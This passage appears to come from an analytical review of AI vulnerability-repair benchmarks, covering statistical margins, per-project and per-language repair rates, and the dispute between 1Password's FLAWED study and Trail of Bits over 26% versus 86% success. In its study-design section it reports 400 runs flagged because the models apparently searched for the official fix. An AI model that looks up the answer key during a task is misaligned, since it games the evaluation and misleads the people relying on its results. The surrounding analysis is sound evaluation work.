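*AgenticRepair* interprets the last set of figures as evidence that the three kinds of information complement each other. The figures are equally consistent with none of the three kinds making any difference on its own.

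The nine-point gap between Claude Code and OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 is more convincing. Claude Code solved 19 more tasks, which would be statistically significant if the two had different results on fewer than 94 tasks. That seems likely, since neither solved the 67 hardest tasks and both probably solved many of the easy ones.

All these calculations treat the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same project share code, build tools and often the same kinds of mistakes. An agent that can't build a project will fail all of its tasks together. If a benchmark has $m$ tasks per project and the correlation between outcomes within a project is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of

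$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

PatchBench has 6.7 tasks per project on average. If results within a project had a modest correlation of 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the margin of error would widen from 6.6 to 8.3 points. It would widen further if a few projects supplied most of the tasks.

### Averages over tasks and over projects

SEC-bench is such a case. Seven of its 32 projects supply 194 of its 300 tasks, and *AgenticRepair* gives the tool's strict results for each of them:

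| Project | Tasks | Repaired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAC | 43 | 33 | 76.7% |
| mruby | 40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| ImageMagick | 31 | 28 | 90.3% |
| libxml2 | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| LibreDWG | 20 | 17 | 85.0% |
| php-src (the PHP language) | 19 | 12 | 63.2% |
| exiv2 (a library for image metadata) | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |

There are two ways to average these results. If $n_i$ is the number of tasks from project $i$, $k_i$ the number repaired and $M$ the number of projects, the averages are

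$$\text{over tasks} = \frac{\sum k_i}{\sum n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{over projects} = \frac{1}{M}\sum \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The repair rate averaged over tasks is 74% (144 of 194). GPAC has more than four times as many tasks as exiv2, so it counts proportionally more in this average. Weighting the seven projects equally gives an average of 69%.

Most papers report only the average over tasks. If AgenticRepair had repaired all 43 GPAC flaws, its rate on these seven projects would have risen by five percentage points, even without any improvement elsewhere. The average over projects is more useful to a maintainer of some other project, but many SEC-bench projects have only one or two tasks. A project with a single task can score only 0% or 100%, yet it would count as much as GPAC. It's best to report both averages and the number of tasks per project.

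Exiv2 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the averages. Without it, both are about 77%. Its low rate looks more like a fault in how the tool wrote its patches than a failure to understand the flaws, and probably has little to do with how hard the code is to repair. All eight failed patches edited at least one of the files that the developers had changed, but none of them could be applied. They had a median of about 2,000 edited lines across six files, compared with 25 to 64 lines in the other large projects. The two patches that worked were small edits to a single file.

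AgenticRepair's repair rates on the remaining six projects range from 63% to 90%. Each project has only 19 to 43 tasks, so even if the tool were equally good at all six, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in nine. So there is little evidence that PHP is harder for AgenticRepair than ImageMagick, for instance.

The source of the flaws seems to affect repair rates for some agents but not others. SEC-bench has 200 tasks from CVEs and 100 from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. In *EviRepair*, Codex did 26 to 39 percentage points better on the OSS-Fuzz tasks than on the CVE tasks with each of the three models. *EviRepair* attributes this gap to the sanitizer reports that come with the OSS-Fuzz tasks and show where the program crashed. However, the CVE tasks come with such reports too, and AgenticRepair did slightly worse on the OSS-Fuzz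 tasks (70%) than on the CVE tasks (75%). The gap may therefore have more to do with how Codex worked with these models than with the flaws themselves.

### Languages and types of weakness

PatchEval seemed to show in 2025 that Python was by far the hardest of its three languages. A year later, it was the easiest:

| Language | Tasks | Average of 13 systems, November 2025 | Average of nine systems, October 2026 |
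|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 77 | 25% | 75% |
| Go | 83 | 21% | 70% |
| Python | 70 | 9% | 77% |

These averages come from the detailed results in Wei and colleagues' paper and *EviRepair*. The 2025 systems even had the advantage of being told which functions were faulty. Neither paper explains the reversal. Newer models may have overcome a difficulty specific to the Python tasks, or corrections to the benchmark's tests may have helped.

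On CWE-bench, Python again has the lowest score. The best agent for each language scored 75.0% on C and C++, 69.0% on Go, 65.3% on JavaScript and TypeScript, 62.5% on Java, and 58.6% on Python. The three sets of results don't support any general ranking of languages. A language's score probably depends mostly on which flaws and projects each benchmark includes for it.

Repair rates show a more consistent pattern across types of weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort their tasks into ten classes. The hardest were trust boundaries and request handling, where the average agent succeeded in 44.7% of attempts, and authentication and sessions (logins and what keeps a user logged in), with 46.5%. Cryptography was among the easiest, as were supply-chain weaknesses, such as a program running downloaded code without checking it. On PatchEval, *EviRepair* reports its largest advantage over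 the general agents on flaws in authorisation (the rules for who may do what). All the systems did about equally well on SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, because the repair is standard.

The likely reason is that repairing a login or permission system requires deciding which requests are legitimate, and the code often doesn't specify this. For memory flaws, the distance between the mistake and the crash matters more. EviRepair gained little on heap buffer overflows, where the program writes past the end of a block of memory and the repair usually belongs at the point of the crash. It gained most on flaws in which the program uses memory it has already released or a pointer that was never set, where the mistake usually happened earlier and somewhere else.

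*AgenticRepair* also concludes that mistakes in releasing memory are harder to repair, but its figures are too close to show this. The tool repaired 68.6% of the 51 flaws in which a program used memory it had already released, and 74.7% of the 150 overflows and similar errors. That difference of 6.1 percentage points is smaller than the 13-point margin of error for the first group alone. The tool also repaired only two of six flaws in which a program released memory twice or released the wrong memory, but that is a very small sample.

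Small groups are a problem on CWE-bench as well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that the leading model changes from class to class, and argue that a benchmark with only a few classes could rank agents differently. The argument is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak because each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. A rate of 78% on 18 tasks has a margin of error of up to 19 points. If the four leading models were equally good at everything, each would still come first in two or three of the ten classes by luck. In the actual results, two of them led three classes each, one led two, one led one, and the remaining class was a tie.

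Repair size may predict success better than language does. In 2025, the systems that Wei and colleagues tested repaired an average of 32.5% of flaws whose official fix changed one to five lines, but only 7.7% of those whose fix changed more than 20. They repaired none of the seven that required changes to three or more files. Newer agents do far better on long patches. For fixes of 21 to 50 lines, EviRepair averaged about 72% and the two general agents about 56%. Repairs across many files remain difficult, and EviRepair solved none that needed four or more. Only seven of PatchEval's 230 tasks involve three or more files, which is too few to estimate how often agents would manage such repairs in general.

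## Why was the same study read as showing 26% and 86% success?

In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password published 6,480 patches that two AI models had written for six recent vulnerabilities. Their paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that the models seldom produced a complete repair, and 1Password put the share of clean fixes at 26%. Almost six weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits analysed the same data in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (2026) and found that 86% of the patches it selected blocked the supplied exploit. Wheeler's guide now gives both numbers. They differ partly because they cover different patches, but mostly because 1Password measured clean fixes, while Trail of Bits measured whether patches blocked the exploit.

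### Six difficult vulnerabilities

FLAWED stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", meaning patches that look like repairs but aren't. Mierczuk and colleagues began the study on 20 May 2026. They wanted severe flaws in open-source software that already had an official fix but were too recent for the models to have learned it. The official fix also had to be complicated, with changes to several files, functions or code paths. They chose these six:

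| Software | What an attacker could do | Made public in 2026 | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a toolkit for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI | Run code by feeding the agent instructions | 23 April | 10.0 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain extra privileges on a machine they can already use | 29 April | 7.8 |
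| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox, with some action by the user | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

Hoodlet explained the choice of severe flaws in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Defenders most want to fix these flaws quickly, so they may well turn to a language model for help. That is a good reason to study them, but a success rate on six complicated flaws is weak evidence of how well models handle routine patching.

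ChatGPT 5.5 worked in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Each model ran in three modes: it wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the problem freely. Mierczuk and colleagues also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which differed in style, detail and accuracy. Some were deliberately wrong, since a developer may also hand an agent a mistaken diagnosis. With 20 samples per combination, the two models produced

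$$2 \times 6 \times 3 \times 9 \times 20 = 6{,}480$$

patches. An automatic check then read the record of each run and flagged 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. Mierczuk and colleagues left these out of the results, which leaves 6,080.

### Two models as graders

The model that wrote each patch also graded it, starting fresh with a separate prompt, and the rival model graded it too. The published rates average the two grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work. Averaging can offset differences in strictness, but it can't correct a mistake that both models make.

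The graders sorted the patches into five classes, which 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, nothing else changed (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, but the patch wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed | about 49.4% |
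| Vulnerability fixed, but the patch added a new one | about 2.4% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, and the patch added a new one | 2.1% |

1Password combines the last three classes into a single figure of 53.9%. The 2.1% comes from SANS, a security training company, and the other two shares can be calculated using the study's finding that 4.5% of all patches added a new vulnerability.

A patch in the second class might, for example, reject valid input along with malicious input. Another might replace a list of what the program allows with a list of what it forbids, which is less safe because the new list may be incomplete.

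More than a third of the patches in the first two classes were also fragile, because they blocked the route to dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, text from a user could reach a component that executes text as instructions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but other input might still reach the component. A proper repair replaces the component with a restricted one. Some of the "clean" fixes are therefore close to symptom patches.

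On its *Off-by-1 Labs* page, which presents the team behind the study, 1Password subtracts the fragile patches and puts the share of robust fixes at 17%. It also says that 20% of patches change the application's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability". That understates the problem, because the 20% is a share of all patches. Of the patches that fixed the vulnerability without adding another, 44% wrongly changed the program's behaviour.

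### How far to trust the grades

Mierczuk and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand. According to Trail of Bits, when models graded their own patches, their classifications matched those of the human reviewers in 65.9% of cases. The two models' classifications differed on 36.8% of the patches.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the reviewers used each of the five classes about as often as the models did, random choices would match about 35% of the time. Correcting for this gives an agreement score of roughly 0.47. The two people who read the Vul4Py patches reached 0.67, but their task was easier because they only had to accept or reject each patch.

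The models agreed with the reviewers 87.7% of the time on whether a patch had fixed the original vulnerability, but only 70.5% of the time on whether it had introduced new bugs. The 26% success rate depends on both judgments, so it is less reliable than the finding that about half the patches left the vulnerability open. Even if every error on the first question went in the same direction, that share would be between 39% and 64%.

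Three of the vulnerabilities show what kinds of mistakes the graders made.

For Copy Fail, the Linux developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next commit. The graders used the faulty version as their standard. Mierczuk and colleagues later compared 783 patches with the corrected fix and found the same error in 248. The graders had caught it in only 24. As Davi Ottenheimer points out in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), anyone with the published patches can repeat this count without relying on a model's judgement. The official fix restored older code, so an agent that did the same may have reintroduced the error without seeing the fix.

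The 224 patches that the graders missed make up 3.7% of the total. Counting them would raise the share of patches that added a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. If all 224 had been counted as clean fixes, the corrected share of clean fixes would be 22%.

About 40% of the Chrome patches that used the right overall design moved the flaw into another function instead of removing it. The graders also called many of these patches clean.

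The graders were too strict on ActiveMQ. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts there penalised a behaviour change that the repair was supposed to make. The prompts also included an instruction to leave existing tests alone, although a correct repair sometimes requires updating a test.

Trail of Bits uses these errors to argue that the 26% has no credible basis. But the errors on Linux and Chrome make the models look better than they were, and seem to affect more patches than the error on ActiveMQ, so correcting all three could well lower the success rate.

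### An average over very different cases

The share of clean fixes ranged from 3% on one vulnerability to 60% on another, so the average depends heavily on which six vulnerabilities the study included. Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average. If the six were a random sample of complicated vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 49%.

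The margin is this large because the 6,080 patches cover only six vulnerabilities. Treating every patch as independent would give a margin of 1.1 points. But a thousand patches for Exim, while very informative about how these models repair that one flaw, are little help in predicting how they would do on a seventh vulnerability. A study with 20 patches for each of 50 vulnerabilities would have used far less model time and shown more about patching in general.

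The prompts made a difference too. 1Password reports the rates with correct and incorrect information. 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese article on the study by the columnist Yamashita, adds two more:

| What the prompt contained | Clean fixes |
|---|---|
| Carefully checked, correct information and guidance | 31% |
| No guidance on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% |
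| Wrong information about the cause or the fix | 15% |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% |

Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points, while suggesting a wrong fix lowered it by 17. Yamashita writes that the models sometimes followed a wrong instruction even after their own commands had returned information that contradicted it.

Ottenheimer quotes a much larger gap from the August paper, with a "fix rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. That rate may include fixes that changed the program's behaviour, or it may cover only some of the prompts. It can't be the rate of clean fixes over all six vulnerabilities if 1Password's 31% is right.

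### What Trail of Bits counted

Trail of Bits objects to combining all these conditions in one headline number. Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, and they account for 22% of the data. In one of the three modes, which accounts for 36% of the data, the agent couldn't build or run anything. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for ChatGPT and high for Claude, and nobody tested whether a higher setting would have helped.

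Testing how agents cope with bad advice makes sense, because they will get some in practice. But the average success rate then depends on how many bad prompts the researchers wrote, and there is no reason to think that real developers give bad advice in two of every nine prompts. The average also depends on how often the researchers banned testing. An agent may sometimes have to work without a program it can run, but probably not in a third of all repairs.

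Trail of Bits therefore kept only the patches from runs in which the agent could execute code and had not been told to apply a wrong fix. It also excluded runs flagged for seeking the official fix. Of the remaining 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

This changes two things at once, the set of patches and the definition of success. Trail of Bits doesn't give the share of clean fixes among its 3,067 patches, but the published numbers set an upper limit. The 26.0% corresponds to about 1,581 clean fixes. Even if every one of them were among the 3,067, only

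$$\frac{1581}{3067} \approx 52\%$$

of those patches would be clean fixes. The true share is probably lower, since agents with wrong advice produced some clean fixes too. Choosing different patches can therefore account for at most 26 of the 60 percentage points between the two headlines. At least 34 points come from counting a blocked exploit instead of a clean fix.

The wrong-fix prompts matter even less than the criticism suggests. If none of the patches written with those prompts had been clean, the other prompts would still average only 33%.

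Here are the different definitions of success, from the most generous to the strictest:

| What counts as success | Patches | Graded by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 3,067 | Recorded test results | 86% |
| The vulnerability is fixed | 6,080 | Two models | 48.5% |
| The patch also adds no new vulnerability | 6,080 | Two models | 46.1% |
| It also makes no wrong change to behaviour | 6,080 | Two models | 26.0% |
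| It is also not fragile | 6,080 | Two models | 17% |

Replaying an exploit is more objective than asking a model, but it tests only one way to reach the flaw. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't prove that the repair is complete. Wheeler calls 86% far too generous as a success rate.

The instructions also favoured the easier goal of blocking the exploit. Agents that had the exploit were supposed to stop as soon as their patch defeated it, while the graders looked for other routes to the same flaw. Trail of Bits is right that this is unfair to the agents, which might have found more of those routes if they had been told to keep looking. But it also makes the 86% less impressive, because these agents could test whether their patch blocked the exploit and were told to stop once it did.

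The 86% is good evidence that these models can usually stop a known attack when they can test their work, which could be valuable until a proper repair is ready. It doesn't measure how many of the patches a maintainer could safely accept. The 26% is a rough estimate of that for six hard vulnerabilities and an artificial mix of working conditions. It suggests that complicated repairs need careful review, but it doesn't show that AI patches in general fail three times out of four.

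The gap was similar on PatchBench, which applied both kinds of check to every patch. On average, the rate of stopping the supplied exploit was 38 points higher than the rate of solving the task.

Mierczuk and colleagues go further. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they argue that reviewers would spend most of their time rejecting patches, and that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. At a 26% success rate, a reviewer would read about four patches for every clean fix. The argument is plausible for flaws like these six, but the study didn't measure how long people take to review or write a patch.

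### How often do people get it wrong?

Ottenheimer's best objection is that the study has no human baseline. A clean-fix rate of 26% might be poor or respectable, depending on how often skilled developers would completely repair the same six flaws on their first try.

He offers his own comparison, putting the human success rate at zero out of two because the first official fixes the paper describes for Linux and the web server freenginx were both faulty. These cases can't be used to estimate a rate, since there are only two and both are in the paper because something had gone wrong.

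Trail of Bits has better data from its consulting work. When it finds vulnerabilities in a client's software, it later checks whether the client's repairs worked. It reviewed the first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 assessments between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of them (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem. The real share may be somewhat higher, because clients sometimes correct a mistake after an informal conversation, before the official review.

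Trail of Bits checked whether the reported problem was gone, so its result is most comparable to the 51.5% of patches in the 1Password study that left the vulnerability open, rather than the 74% that weren't clean fixes. Even this comparison is unfair to the models, because the human developers knew their own software, had detailed reports and were free to test, and their vulnerabilities weren't selected for difficulty. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would require the same tasks and working conditions.

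It also published results from Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI, in which agents write patches for open-source projects and engineers direct and check the work. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They merged 126, 91 of them without visible revision to the security fix. They closed the other 60, mostly because other work had replaced them or for reasons of policy or scope. They explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds.

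Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later commits to these projects for fixes to problems its own patches had caused. It found at least 15 such problems, ten of them functional bugs, but no exploitable vulnerability. The search started from later changes to the same files, so it would miss any problem that nobody had fixed yet. The results are encouraging, but they come from agents working with expert engineers, which is close to what 1Password recommends. Neither side argues that maintainers should accept patches unread.

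The 1Password paper presents one of the closed pull requests as a case study. The pull request was meant to fix a memory flaw in freenginx, but it left one vulnerable path open and could crash the server while it cleaned up after a request. Trail of Bits accepts this criticism. The maintainer's separate fix closed all three paths but introduced the same crash. Both the agent and the maintainer had kept an object in memory longer without considering what would happen if the request ended early.

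### Earlier research that the study left out

In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) objects that the paper claims there is "very little prior work" and cites only 19 sources, most of them company blog posts. It doesn't mention AutoPatchBench, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. She also criticises the paper for calling comments from three industry colleagues "peer review", and calls for a correction or retraction.

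The missing citations probably did some harm, although they don't make the measurement wrong. In Meta's earlier work, experts rejected most of the patches that passed the automatic comparison. Mierczuk and colleagues found similar problems with their own graders, yet 1Password still led with the graders' figures. If the researchers had known about Meta's work, they might have had people grade a smaller set of patches instead.

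Ottenheimer's accusation of disinformation goes too far. His main evidence for the grading errors comes from the paper, where Mierczuk and colleagues describe the Linux and Chrome problems and report how often the graders agreed with people. They also released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 they had excluded, which allowed Trail of Bits to do its own analysis. The fairer complaint is that these problems appear deep in the paper, while the announcement gave the 26% figure without mentioning them.

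CyberScoop's news coverage dropped still more of the context, reporting that generative AI is more likely to leave a hole or add a new bug than to close a vulnerability. That matches the study's average for two models and six difficult flaws, but it sounds like a finding about AI patches in general.

### Who has an interest in which number?

1Password sells security products, and the study was its new research team's first project. The team's web page shows the findings next to links to 1Password's product demonstrations. A striking result about unreliable AI patches was good publicity for the team.

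Trail of Bits has a more direct interest in the dispute. Its Patch the Planet programme is part of OpenAI's Daybreak initiative and produced 64 pull requests across 19 projects in its first week, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The 1Password paper reported poor results for an OpenAI model and criticised a patch from the programme. Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits herself, adds that all three authors had last worked there.

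Both sides therefore had reasons to prefer the number they put first. But the data are public, and the main facts aren't in dispute. Trail of Bits concedes the faults in its freenginx patch and the limits of the 86%. Its criticism relies on the 248 faulty Linux patches reported in 1Password's own paper.

### What 1Password changed in October

1Password revised its work on 26 October 2026. It had presented the original findings under the heading "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". The revised post is about how the quality of information affects a model's ability to patch "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The paper's title changed in the same way, from "Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches" to "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", as Yamashita gives it. Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but, according to a note under the revised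 post, not of the updates.

At the start of its revised post, 1Password now says that the 26% includes prompts "of mixed correctness" and that results varied widely between vulnerabilities, then immediately gives the 31% and 15% figures. It told critics that it had wanted to imitate the constraints developers work under, such as default settings, cost limits and wrong information. It accepts that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and suggests studying whether stronger verification would improve the results. It also passes on Anthropic's advice to verify patches by running them rather than only reading them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

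The post and the August paper also differ on what the researchers had expected. In the paper, they predicted that more than 30% of attempts would fail to fix the vulnerability or would add a new one, and the results confirmed this. According to the revised post, they had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes, which was far too optimistic. Both predictions could be right only if the failure rate fell between 30% and 33%.

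The new framing addresses the complaint that readers would mistake the study for a test of ordinary patching. The main results have not changed: 26.0% of patches were clean fixes, 20.1% changed behaviour wrongly, and 53.9% failed or added a vulnerability. In Yamashita's account of the revised paper, the share of patches with a new vulnerability is still 4.5%, although including the Linux patches that the graders missed would raise it to about 8%.
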